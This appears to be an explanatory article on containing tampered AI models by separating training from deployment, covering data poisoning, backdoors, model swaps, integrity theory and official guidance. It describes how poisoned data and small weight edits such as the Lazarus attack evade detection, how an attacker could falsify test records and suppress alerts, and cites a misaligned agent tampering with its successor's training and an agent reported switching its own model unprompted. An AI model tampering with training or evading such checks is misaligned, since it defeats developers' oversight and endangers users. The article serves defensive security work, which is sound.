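# Separating Training and Deployment Environments to Contain Tampered AI Models

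## Models, environments and the kinds of tampering

Separating training and deployment environments is a security practice in which an AI developer keeps the systems that produce a model apart from the systems that run it for users. Developers hope that if somebody tampers with one side, the other will be unaffected, or the damage will at least be small enough to undo. Software companies have long kept development machines separate from live services for similar reasons. Tampering here means any unauthorized change to a model, its training data or the software around it that is intended to alter the model's behaviour.

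Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what passes between the two sides. AI models complicate the matter because code determines only part of their behaviour. A training program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to fit patterns in data. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of the company's security framework for AI, therefore defines a model as a pairing of code and weights, with data taking on some of the role that code plays in ordinary software. Someone who controls the data thus has some control over the model.

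### From raw text to a running server

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes how the team gathered web pages, academic PDFs and other text, cleaned it and removed duplicates. This left a pool of 9 trillion tokens (word fragments). The team drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from that pool for pretraining, the first and longest stage. Two shorter stages followed, one on mathematics, code and question answering, the other on long documents. Post-training then turned the base model into a usable assistant through example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

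Training the version with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. The training program saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, and the engineers restarted the run after crashes. They ran one middle stage twice in parallel and merged the results, and they repeated the post-training stages with different settings before choosing the best result. Over those two months, people and automated jobs read, wrote, compared and discarded sets of weights, and each operation needed an account with permission to perform it.

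Engineers next evaluate the model and then convert it. They often store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization) to make the model cheaper to run. They bundle the weights with the computation graph, the code, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the templates that format a conversation, and the configuration. This bundle, called the model artifact, goes into a model registry, which stores and lists versions for servers to fetch. A server then loads the weights into memory and begins answering users.

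| Stage | What it holds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web pages, documents, licensed data | Anyone who can edit a source; data vendors; the developer's data engineers |
| Preparation | Filtered and labelled data; filtering code | Data engineers; annotators |
| Training | Checkpoints, training code, libraries, logs | Training engineers; the accounts of automated jobs; outside maintainers of libraries |
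| Evaluation | Test sets, scores, the chosen checkpoint | Evaluators; anyone who can edit the experiment records |
| Conversion | The model artifact | Release engineers; authors of conversion tools |
| Registry | Approved versions with their signatures and provenance records | Registry administrators; the operator of the model hub, if a third party runs it |
| Serving | A copy on disk, a copy in memory, user logs | System operators; anyone who gets code running on the server |

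A signature is a cryptographic mark that shows who approved a file and that the file has not changed since. A provenance record is a verifiable account of the data, code and steps that produced a model.

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the path much more finely, into 32 stages, with a boundary wherever the people with access, the exposed files or the means of reaching them change. The scheme is based on earlier literature, not measurements, but its criterion is useful because write permissions matter more than job titles. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) distinguishes between developers, who create or adapt models; system operators, who deploy them; and data custodians, who control permissions on the data. A single company may fill all three roles.

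### The two environments and what joins them

The training environment consists of the machines, storage, accounts and networks that a developer uses to prepare data and to train or fine-tune models. The production environment consists of the ones that run a released model for its users. Both definitions include accounts because even two data centres on different continents are poorly separated if one administrator password gives access to both.

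The training and production environments need some connection so that models can be deployed. The hand-off is the approved step that moves a model artifact from training to production. Any other connection between the environments is a side path, such as a storage bucket that both training jobs and live servers can write to.

The software that automatically builds models and hands them off to deployment can also become a side path between the two environments, because its permissions go well beyond delivering a file. Batzolis and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who takes over this software. The attacker could insert a poisoned model into the deployment workflow, alter the experiment records so that the model appears to have passed its tests, disable the filters on its outputs and suppress the alerts.

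Containment limits how far tampering spreads after it happens. Suppose a thief steals a training engineer's password. Requiring a hardware key at login is prevention, because the thief can't get in with the password alone. An alarm that goes off when a checkpoint changes at three in the morning is detection. Containment is giving the engineer's account no rights over the registry or the servers, so that even if the thief overwrites checkpoints, users keep getting the old model while the company works out what happened.

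Separating training and deployment environments can serve more than one of these purposes. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends isolating training environments both to reduce unauthorized access and to limit the effect of compromised components on the training process. The second benefit is a form of containment, but it concerns damage to training. The claim that isolation also protects users in the deployment environment needs its own evidence. Containment also depends on detection more than the definitions suggest, because if nobody notices the tampering, the developer will eventually approve the tampered model and release it.

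A corrupted model can move from training to production through the usual hand-off or another connection between the two environments. Tampering can also spread from production back to training if an intruder on a live server finds credentials that work in the training environment, or if user conversations and ratings are used in the next round of training.

### Where tampering enters

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes between attackers who control training data, those who control the model's parameters and those who control source code. Slightly finer categories are useful for studying how tampering spreads.

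Training data is the earliest point at which an attacker can tamper with a model. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might publish code samples in which a rare comment always precedes an insecure login routine, and wait for a crawler to collect them. A model that learns the association has a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue that accompanies its framework, notes that poisoning can happen before the data reaches the developer, while it is in storage, or during tuning.

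Attackers can also get in through training code. Google cites an attack on a nightly build of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, in which installing the build also installed a compromised dependency that ran a malicious program. Google also warns that a backdoor in the code that defines the network's structure can survive complete retraining, even on clean data.

An attacker can also change the weights directly, either by editing values in a checkpoint or by replacing the legitimate weights with a tampered set, which is called a model swap. For example, an engineer with write access to checkpoint storage could overwrite a legitimate checkpoint with one trained elsewhere.

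The parts of a model artifact other than its weights get less attention. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists malicious adapters (small add-on sets of weights), unsafe model code and manipulated tokenizers alongside tampered weights. An altered conversation template, for example, could add an extra instruction to every exchange, and checking only the weights would not reveal it.

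Finally, an attacker could tamper with a model in the memory of a running server. Google cites critical flaws in TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, that allowed outsiders to run their own code remotely. An intruder with that access might alter the loaded weights and leave the file on disk untouched, with its signature still valid. Reloading the clean file would undo the change, at least until the intruder repeated it. This tampering never goes through the hand-off, whereas poisoned data and altered training code normally reach users inside an artifact that the developer intends to release.

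### The adversaries

Outsiders have no legitimate access, but they can poison public data or break in. Compromised suppliers control something the developer installs or downloads, such as a library, a pretrained model or a labelled dataset, so the developer itself lets their changes in. Insiders have real credentials. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that an insider may have access to logs, data stores, model versions and deployment settings, so one account with overly broad permissions can reach both the training and deployment environments.

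In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret modifications to frontier models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge nation-states the most likely attackers. Nation-states can recruit insiders or compromise suppliers as well as break in. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers and single out executives, since senior leaders often have authority to override security controls. A rule that two people must approve each release gives little protection if the chief executive can waive it. The report's main list leaves out financially motivated criminals, because ransomware and theft pay better than corrupting a model's behaviour.

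AI agents are the newest possible source of tampering. Developers already use them to write code, which gives the agents access to training systems, and Banerjee and Aarne describe how a misaligned agent might tamper with the training of its successor. They thought the models of the time probably lacked the ability, but expected that to change soon. In September 2026 Collins, in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported that the testing lab Irregular had seen an agent change its own underlying model. This is much less serious than corrupting a successor, but the agent did change a model from the inside without a human ordering it.

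### Why Banerjee and Aarne put data first

Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning the main route both for degrading a model and for planting hidden behaviour in it, largely because attackers can get access to the data. Pretraining data comes mostly from public sources, so an attacker can poison it without breaking into any system, but cannot know whether the text will survive filtering or have the intended effect on the model. Post-training data is mostly private, and usually only an insider can reach it. But an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than pretraining data.

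They also doubt that filtering training data can prevent this kind of tampering. In one experiment, 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor. They calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens on which a model with 5 trillion weights might train. The experiment only tested models of up to 13 billion weights, so the calculation relies on a long extrapolation.

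Direct edits to weights rank lower because Banerjee and Aarne expect them to be noticed. Pruning sets weights to zero, and the zeros remain in the model as evidence. Adding random noise sharply raises the model's prediction error, which developers will see if they log it at each checkpoint.

These edits are crude, though, and the argument fits careful edits less well. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes an attack called Lazarus, in which the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos altered 10 rarely active neurons in a model with eight billion weights. The resulting agent worked normally on a server repair for three turns, then met a "connection refused" error and told the terminal to download and run an outside script. Such a small change probably would not disturb the error curve at all. This is only one demonstration, but it makes ease of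 detection look like a weaker reason to rank direct edits below poisoned public data. A decent reason remains, which is that the attacker needs write access to the weights.

Banerjee and Aarne worry about model swaps, even though other attacks on weights are ranked low. In a swap, the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. A competently trained substitute may not show zeroed weights or a sudden rise in error. As a defence, they favour signing checkpoints and verifying provenance at each stage of development.

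Separation protects against some of these routes much better than others. A swap requires write access somewhere along the path, which permissions can block. But poisoned data enters through ordinary collection, and its effects reach deployment when the developer deliberately transfers the trained model.

### Why a tampered model is hard to inspect

A reviewer who suspects tampered source code can read the changed lines, or rebuild the program from a trusted copy and compare the results. Neither works well on weights. No line in a weights file corresponds to "insert a flaw when this comment appears", and ordinary training changes the weights at every step, so comparing two checkpoints shows many legitimate changes. Rebuilding fails too because training is not deterministic, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. Saving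 a full snapshot at every step would help, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to take a prohibitive amount of storage without better methods.

Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so a hash becomes useful. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Operators can compare the served model's hash with a reference hash from the approved version. This would expose Lazarus or a swap, provided the reference is clean, but it cannot expose poisoning that predates the reference hash.

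The remaining option is to examine the model itself. Behavioural tests, which send the model inputs and study its answers, tend to miss a backdoor whose trigger the testers never try. Analysis of the model's internal workings can often find backdoors that such tests miss, according to Banerjee and Aarne, but it takes substantial resources on large models and attackers can design backdoors to evade it. The UK government assumes that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. Batzolis and colleagues also cite research on models that appear benign at full precision but behave differently once quantized, so a clean result on the checkpoint does not show that the converted file the servers load is safe.

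## What security theory predicts about containment

A developer who cannot recognise a tampered model by examining it has to rely on controls over who and what can change it. The US military had a similar problem in the 1970s, when many users began sharing one computer and a careless or hostile program could corrupt files that more important programs relied on. Kenneth Biba proposed a solution in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His solution remains a common starting point for theory about integrity, meaning that nobody has improperly changed a system or its data.

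### Biba's integrity levels

Military rules at the time dealt mainly with secrecy. To show what they missed, Biba used the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs read it, so it can't be secret. But logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. Biba therefore gave each file an integrity level based on how much damage sabotaging it could do, and each program a level based mainly on how trustworthy its user was.

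Under his strict integrity policy, a program may read a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's own. It may write to a file only if the file's level is no higher than its own. (Another rule stops programs from invoking more trusted ones.)

Together these restrictions prevent information from flowing to a higher integrity level. If program P reads file A and then writes file B, reading requires il(P) ≤ il(A) and writing requires il(B) ≤ il(P), where il(x) is the integrity level of x. It follows that il(B) ≤ il(A). The same reasoning applies to each further step, so information can't end up in a file more trusted than the one it came from, however many programs pass it along.

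The restriction on writing stops direct sabotage, such as overwriting the database. The restriction on reading stops indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program does harm because it uses bad data or a bad subroutine. Biba compared direct sabotage to a knife attack and indirect sabotage to poison hidden in food.

Biba acknowledged that the guarantee depends on how well people assign the levels. He also assumed that someone had first established that each program behaved properly, and he left faults inside a program to program verification, which means proving what the code does. Nobody can yet verify a large language model this way, so his assumption is much harder to justify for a model than for a payroll program.

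### Public training data under Biba's rules

Suppose a training job reads public web pages and writes a checkpoint that a production server later loads. The pages get a low integrity level because strangers can edit some of them, and the server gets a high one because it answers millions of users. By Biba's proof, the checkpoint can rank no higher than the lowest-ranked page used to train it, so the server may not read it. A developer who followed the strict policy would have to give up either training on public data or deploying the model.

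Biba also described looser policies. Under one of them, the low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted file it has read. A training job would drop to the level of an anonymous web page after reading its first batch of data, and could then write only files at that level or below. Biba conceded that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and only a restart restores its level.

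The low-water mark also ignores quantity, so one bad page counts as much as a million. This is less crude than it looks for a model trained on trillions of tokens, given the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

The ring policy is closer to what AI developers do. A program keeps its integrity level and may read anything, but it may not write to a higher level. The program must therefore check what it reads. Developers similarly let training jobs read the web and rely on filters to remove poisoned text. Biba's protection against indirect sabotage no longer applies, so preventing such sabotage depends on the filter.

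The filter also needs protection. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker who replaces a good filter with a less accurate one or corrupts the data used to develop it. They recommend requiring several people to authorise filter updates, and planting known malicious samples to check that the filter still catches them. This test covers only the samples the filter's owners thought of, which may not include the attacker's.

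Biba also sketched an audit policy that blocks nothing but records a corruption level for each file, meaning the lowest integrity level of any information that could have influenced it. If an AI developer kept such labels and later learned that a data vendor had supplied poisoned examples, labels specific enough to identify the vendor would show which checkpoints and merged models might need replacing.

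### Clark and Wilson's certified procedure

Businesses need a legitimate way to move programmers' work into production. Young's university lecture notes, *Foundations of Computer Security*, describe Steve Lipner's model of a commercial data centre. Programmers develop and test applications on a nonproduction system, possibly with invented data, and moving an application into production requires a special process that managers control and audit. Lipner combined secrecy labels with Biba's integrity levels so that system programmers could not use or modify production software.

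But Lipner's labels also blocked releases. Moving a program from development to production means changing its labels, and Young notes that neither of the models Lipner combined offers an obvious way to do that. Lipner had to add a special permission for system controllers, which is an early version of the hand-off. This permission also creates an account with authority on both sides of the boundary, which an attacker would want more than any other account.

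David Clark and David Wilson gave the exception a more general form in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They distinguished between constrained data, which must stay valid, and unconstrained data, such as what a clerk types. Users may alter constrained data only through transformation procedures, programs that someone has certified to keep valid data valid. A procedure that accepts unconstrained data must either convert every possible input into valid data or reject it. The system restricts which users may run which procedures on which data, and logs the results. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

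Untrusted data can thus enter a trusted system, but only through a procedure that someone has examined. The scheme fits the hand-off as follows:

| Clark and Wilson's term | In bookkeeping | In the hand-off |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained data | An invoice as the clerk typed it | A candidate checkpoint from training |
| Transformation procedure | The program that posts entries to the ledger | Testing, conversion, approval and registration |
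| Constrained data | The ledger | The approved artifact in the model registry |
| Integrity verification procedure | Checking that the books balance | Comparing the served model with the approved version |
| Separation of duty | The person who certifies the posting program cannot post entries | The engineer who certifies the release process cannot release models through it |

Developers have no conclusive test for whether a model contains a backdoor, so nobody can certify that the hand-off from training to deployment will reject every tampered checkpoint. An accounting program, by comparison, can check whether debits equal credits, and an entry that fails is invalid by definition.

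A developer can certify narrower claims: that a file came from a particular training run, that certain people approved it, and that nobody has changed it since. Like the hash comparison described earlier, certifying these claims protects against someone swapping the model later but not against poisoned data.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend controls of this narrower kind. They want several people to authorise each deployment, and an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. They also want a log of who approved the model, which tests it underwent and how the developer intended it to behave. Investigators can then compare the record of intended behaviour with what the model later does.

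A hand-off can depart from Clark and Wilson's rules and still be reasonable. Nash and Poland examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions and found that it failed the rules, even though its integrity policy was well defined and sensible and included separation of duty. The rules are more useful for finding what a hand-off leaves unchecked than for deciding whether it is acceptable.

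### Tampering inherited from a trusted tool

So far the tools doing the work have been assumed to be sound. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson's (1984) Turing Award lecture, showed why that assumption is risky. His example was a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run.

Thompson altered a C compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, the program would accept both the correct password and one known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have spotted this. But the compiler was itself written in C, and developers used the existing compiler to build each new version. Thompson therefore added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the new version. After compiling this once and installing the result, he could delete the alterations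 from the source. The compiler would keep reproducing them even though no source code contained them.

In "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and noted that he could have attacked an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode instead of the C compiler. The lecture shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often attackers manage one.

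Separating two environments can't protect them from a compromised tool that both rely on. Training jobs and production servers often use the same machine-learning library. If an attacker compromises that library at its source, each environment may install the tampered version through its normal update process, without anything crossing the boundary between them.

Models can also serve the same role as the compiler, because developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a hidden loyalty to its successors through this synthetic data. They cite research on subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait generates data that has no apparent connection to the trait, and a second model trained on that data still acquires it. This only worked when both models derived from the same base model, which is common within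 a single company. Thompson's compiler copied its alterations exactly, whereas a trait that spreads through training data might weaken or disappear. The analogy therefore supports Banerjee and Aarne's recommendation to record which model produced each piece of data, but it doesn't prove that such loyalties would persist.

David Wheeler's doctoral dissertation describes a countermeasure to Thompson's attack. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. A mismatch with no innocent explanation suggests tampering. The comparison requires that the same inputs always give the same output, which ordinary training runs don't guarantee. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on replicable training runs that outsiders could audit. An exact rerun would expose altered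 tools or swapped weights but not data poisoning, because it would reproduce any backdoor that came from the data.

### The containment argument

Developers who rely on separation to protect users are implicitly making an argument with four premises:

1. Tampering begins in only one of the two environments.
2. The hand-off is the only connection between them.
3. The hand-off stops tampered models.
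4. A clean copy exists from which to restore whatever the attacker changed.

If the first three premises are true, tampering in training never reaches users. The fourth lets the developer repair the environment the attacker reached. Each premise can fail separately, with different consequences.

An attacker who controls a shared library, or an account like that of Lipner's system controllers, can tamper with the training and deployment environments at the same time. Even a perfect boundary between them would not prevent this. The remedy is for the environments to share less, for example by having different administrators and not installing the same update in both on the same day.

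If a side path exists, an attacker can bypass the hand-off and its checks, however good they are. Security tests of cloud platforms have found such paths. Lipner's programmers could test with invented data, but AI developers often want to train on real conversations. This creates a second approved connection, from production back to training, which needs its own check.

Confidential computing can close some side paths. It runs code in a protected area of the processor, separated from the operating system, so that an intruder who controls the operating system can't easily alter the computation. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022), a review of the technique, lists guarantees for the full machine-learning pipeline as future work. It also notes that dividing a pipeline among parties who don't trust one another leaves a broad attack surface. Each division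 adds a hand-off that somebody has to secure. A protected processor will also still train a backdoored model if the data it receives contains the backdoor.

If the hand-off fails to stop a tampered model, users receive that model with official approval, even though the separation worked as designed. This is the most likely failure for poisoned data, because nobody knows how to write the test that the hand-off procedure would need under Clark and Wilson's scheme.

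Developers may have no clean copy of a model even though they usually keep old versions. If the poisoned data has been in the training set for a year, the previous release may contain the same backdoor as the current one. The developer would then have to retrain the model or go back to a checkpoint from before the poisoned data was added, if anyone can establish when that was.

### How much separation changes the odds

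A simple calculation shows how the second and third premises interact. Suppose that an attacker has already tampered with something in the training environment. Let s be the chance that the tampering finds a side path into production, and g the chance that it passes the check at the hand-off. Production stays clean only if both routes fail. If the routes are independent, this has a chance of (1 − s)(1 − g), so the chance that tampering reaches production is

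1 − (1 − s)(1 − g).

Suppose the developer separates the environments more strictly, cutting s from 0.5 to 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| | Loose separation (s = 0.5) | Strict separation (s = 0.05) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak hand-off check (g = 0.9) | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.045 |
| Strong hand-off check (g = 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.145 | 0.405 |

The same engineering work reduces the total nine times as much when the hand-off check is strong. In general, reducing s by some amount reduces the total by that amount times (1 − g), because closing a side path only helps when the hand-off would have stopped the tampering. The total can never fall below g, however strict the separation.

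The value of g depends on the attack as well as on the developer. A hand-off that verifies where a file came from might have a low g for a model swap and a high one for poisoned data. A company could then be in the bottom row of the table for swaps and the top row for poisoning with the same equipment, and a single figure for how well separation works would not show this difference.

The formula also leaves out what happens after tampering arrives. Two developers with the same 0.145 chance could suffer very different harm if one can restore a clean model within an hour and the other has to retrain.

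Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation, and one stolen credential can break it. Suppose a release administrator's account can both write directly to production and approve models at the hand-off. If the chance that the attacker has stolen this account is 0.1, and otherwise s is 0.05 and g is 0.1, the chance that tampering reaches production is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.145, or about 0.23. It would be 0.145 if the account could not be stolen. Even if the developer closed every other side path and made the check perfect, the chance would still be 0.1. To lower it further, the developer would have to protect the account or split its powers.

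Assuming independence can make the estimate too low or too high. If a developer estimates s and g as if the account were safe, the formula gives 0.145, which is too low. Including the possibility of theft raises s to 0.145 and g to 0.19, and the formula then gives about 0.31. This is too high because the formula treats the two routes as separate chances for the attacker, when the same theft often opens both.

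An attacker has to get past several checks in a row during the hand-off from training to deployment, and weaknesses shared by those checks make this easier. Suppose two reviewers each have a 0.3 chance of missing a tampered model. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.09. If both rely on the same test report and the attacker has altered it, the second reviewer adds almost no protection.

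## How training and production are kept apart

A developer who wants to contain tampering has to close every connection between training and production except the hand-off. Governments and standards bodies now ask AI developers for some version of this separation. Their reasons differ, and this affects which connections a developer is likely to close.

### What official texts require

The most direct requirement is in provision 6.3 of the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice, which says developers should create dedicated environments for development and model tuning. Technical controls must enforce the separation and apply least privilege, which means giving each account only the permissions it needs. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, repeats the provision word for word in its standard *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). National standards bodies had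 until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any standards that conflict with it.

A similar rule already covers software in general. Under control 8.31 of ISO/IEC 27001, development, testing and production environments "shall be separated and secured", according to *ISO 27001 A.8.31*, a page by the compliance vendor AuditFront. The companion guidance (ISO/IEC, 2022) adds that no single person should be able to change both development and production without prior review and approval. This would restrict the powerful accounts that Lipner's model gave to system controllers.

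NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) covers training but not deployment. It gives high priority to separating and protecting each environment, including the one for model training. Its AI-specific advice on this point is weaker, saying that organisations should consider separating execution environments "to the extent feasible". It is firmer about storage, recommending that weights be kept apart from training data, and that reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, be kept apart from both.

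NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) mainly covers production. Seven agencies from five countries wrote it for organisations that run models others developed. A company that both trains and serves its own models would have to combine the two documents and work out for itself how to move models from training to production.

RAND's guide lists the threats that each control addresses. For MT.TES-2, its control on isolating training environments, it lists supply-chain vulnerabilities, misconfiguration and model theft. It lists data poisoning under a different control, on least privilege, which is consistent with the theory that isolation does little to stop poisoning.

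### Secrecy as the reason for separation

The UK government explains provision 6.3 mainly as a way to keep training data confidential. Non-public data should be present only in the training and development environments, so production needs a separate environment. This rule addresses information leaking out of training, whereas tampering reaches production when someone in the training environment can change what the production servers run.

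Suppose a company's training jobs can upload files to the folder that live servers load models from, but no server can read the training data. The private data stays where the government wants it, but anyone who takes over a training job can still replace the live model. An auditor could object by citing the general demand for separation and least privilege, but not by citing the confidentiality argument.

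That argument also does not apply to a developer who trains only on public data, which is the easiest data for outsiders to poison. It is incomplete even for private data, because models can memorise and recite their training data, as Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* notes. Some private data may therefore cross into production inside the model.

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which a UK ministry commissioned, lists tampering and unauthorised deployments among the threats that provision 6.3 addresses. Other provisions help by requiring developers to assess access controls on training pipelines and publish hashes of the model components they give to others. Containment also relies on the ability to restore a known good state, but the Code only recommends having it. Sotiropoulos concedes that restoration may not always be possible and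 that the developer may have to train a new model.

So a developer could follow the Code's stated reason closely and still leave a clear path for tampered weights. To close that path, the developer has to check who can write to each shared component, as well as who can read it.

### The layers of isolation

Engineers can separate two environments at several levels, and a gap in one can undo the others.

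| Layer | Side path that separation closes | What sharing leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and identities | A training login or job token that also works in production | One stolen credential reaches both environments |
| Networks | Direct connections from training machines to live servers | An intruder on a training machine can probe and attack the servers |
| Storage | Training jobs writing where servers load models | A job can replace a live model without touching a server |
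| Encryption keys | Training staff or jobs using production's keys | A tampered file encrypted with the right key looks legitimate |
| Build systems | One service building software for both sides | One altered tool can tamper with both |
| Accelerators | Training jobs running on chips that hold live models | A job that escapes its container may reach a live model in memory |
| Administrators | One person or team with top-level rights over both | Whoever controls that account can switch off the other layers |

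The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments (SS-08-031)*, a standard for a US state's computer systems, requires different logon procedures and passwords for the two environments. It either bans developers from production or limits them to troubleshooting, with all their activity recorded. Automated jobs need the same treatment as people, because a training pipeline has its own credentials. NIST also recommends continuous monitoring for plaintext secrets. A production password pasted into a training script would give access to production despite the separate logins.

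*Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes a network isolation design from the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. An institution with sensitive medical data would get a dedicated cluster on its own network segment, with rules blocking connections to every other tenant and service. The institution would run all the software itself, and the centre would be unable to see or control the work, so the design separates administrators as well as networks. An external assessment was still pending, so nobody had yet independently confirmed that the isolation works.

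Firewall rules change over time, and a temporary exception can stay in place for years. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a system with automated tests for this problem. The tests try to reach public addresses from inside the containers and compare the firewall's rules with the exact list of exceptions. They also check that the containers shut down if a forbidden outbound connection becomes possible. These tests look for ways data could leave the system, but a developer could run similar ones from a training machine against the production network after every update.

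Network rules do little to separate training from production if both use the same storage. Google explains that sharing is tempting because training reads so much data that engineers keep datasets close to the processors. It also warns that an attacker might exploit a model to write to the storage that holds training data for future models. Tampering could then spread from one training run to the next without passing through production. Google's remedy is to give each training job access only to the data it needs. Production servers need to read approved models from the registry, but they don't need to write to training storage.

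The NSA guidance also advises against storing encryption keys in the same place as the files they unlock, and recommends keeping them in a hardware security module, a device that guards keys. Encryption mainly keeps a file secret, and anyone with the key can encrypt a tampered file as easily as a clean one. Signing keys have the same problem, because if any training job can sign a release, the signature shows only that some training job produced the file.

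Build systems are harder to divide, because training and production use much of the same software. *E.3.2 Environmental separation*, part of the P-SSCRM framework for software supply-chain security, calls for remote access to build systems to be rare, logged and approved by several people. Engineers can stagger updates between the two sides more easily if they package the model's weights and architecture together in a compatible format, because, according to Google, each side can then run a different version of the machine-learning framework.

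When training and production share accelerators, software usually separates them. The NSA guidance recommends running models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, but security researchers have sometimes broken through such barriers on commercial platforms. Reserving a whole machine for one environment at a time avoids relying on these barriers.

Administrator access is the most important thing to separate because administrators can change all the other controls. Two environments in one cloud account may have separate logins, networks and storage but still share one owner who can rewrite the rules for all of them. The NSA guidance recommends dedicated workstations for administrative work and two-person control over access to weights. These measures make a powerful account harder to steal or misuse, but the shared point of failure remains unless the environments have separate owners.

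### Enclaves that hold training and serving together

Some of the strictest security designs instead separate systems by whether they need direct access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to withstand the most capable state attackers, places every system that needs such access inside a "weight enclave". This includes systems for training, fine-tuning, serving and research on a model's internal workings. The standard describes the enclaves as air-gapped, although controlled channels still let in new code and requests to the model.

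Keeping training and serving in one enclave makes sense against theft, since every extra place that holds the weights is another place to steal them from. It is less obviously good against tampering, because an intruder inside the enclave may be close to both systems. The enclave runs only authorised software, which should make such an intrusion difficult, but less so for an insider who can get software authorised.

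A developer could pursue both aims by training in one enclave and serving in another. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows several enclaves at different facilities as long as no network connects them directly. Transfers above an enclave's outbound bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Two people would then carry the model between buildings on a drive, which is slow but leaves few other paths between the enclaves.

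### Quarantine for imported models

Many developers start from a model that somebody else trained, so they also take in whatever the supplier or an intermediary put into it. The NSA guidance advises organisations to inspect such a model in a "secure development zone" before running it in their ordinary environment or considering it for tuning, training or deployment. It recommends that they use approved scanners for malicious code where these exist.

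Model files need their own inspection zone because some formats can carry code that runs when a server loads them. Google advises treating models as programs for this reason. The quarantine zone should have no production credentials, no access to internal training data and no permission to write to the registry, so that malicious code in a file could steal or change little.

A bad model file could alter others that are later inspected on the same machine. Google cites a scenario in which a model infected an environment for converting files to SafeTensors, a format for storing weights, and the conversions then produced corrupted models. Wiping the machine after each inspection would protect the next file. Staff should also record a hash of the file they inspected and release exactly that file, because a server that later downloads the model from a public hub may get a newer version that nobody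 examined.

Quarantine protects the developer's systems from a hostile file much better than it protects users from a backdoored model. A scanner can recognise suspicious code but not a backdoor in the weights. The UK government requires organisations to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, but these can miss a backdoor if the testers don't know what triggers it.

### What confidential computing adds

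All the barriers above depend on the honesty of whoever runs the machines. Confidential computing reduces that dependence, because the protected area of the processor shuts out administrators as well as intruders. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists its typical elements: memory encryption, which stops outsiders from reading data during processing; constrained input and output channels, which limit what can leave; and attestation, which lets the hardware prove which code is running in the protected area.

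Attestation is the most useful of these at the hand-off. A developer can encrypt an approved model and have the key service release the key only to a server that proves it is running the approved software. An administrator who copies the encrypted file to another machine can't open it there. An intruder who changes the serving software can't get the key either, because the altered software produces a different proof.

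But attestation shows only which code is running, not whether that code is safe. If reviewers approve a training script that contains a hidden flaw, the hardware will correctly report that the approved script is running. If a protected server loads a backdoored model, the server's protections will also shield the backdoor from interference.

*AI Security Priorities* also calls for the same level of protection during fine-tuning and other post-training work as during serving, because an unprotected step leaves the weights exposed again. Designers have to balance this protection against performance, communication between machines and monitoring. The tradeoff with monitoring is a particular problem for containment, since memory that hides a model from an intruder may also hide signs of tampering from the security team.

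### Promoting the model or promoting its training code

In his example of a company that detects fraud, Sotiropoulos recommends an automated pipeline that moves finished models into production once they have been tested and approved. A registry tracks the model versions and restricts who can change them. Development staff work with synthetic or anonymised transactions.

The alternative is to promote the training code. Data scientists write and test the code in development, using a small or synthetic dataset. After reviewers approve the code, a restricted pipeline inside the production boundary runs it on the real data. Users get the model from that run, and the data scientists discard the one trained in development.

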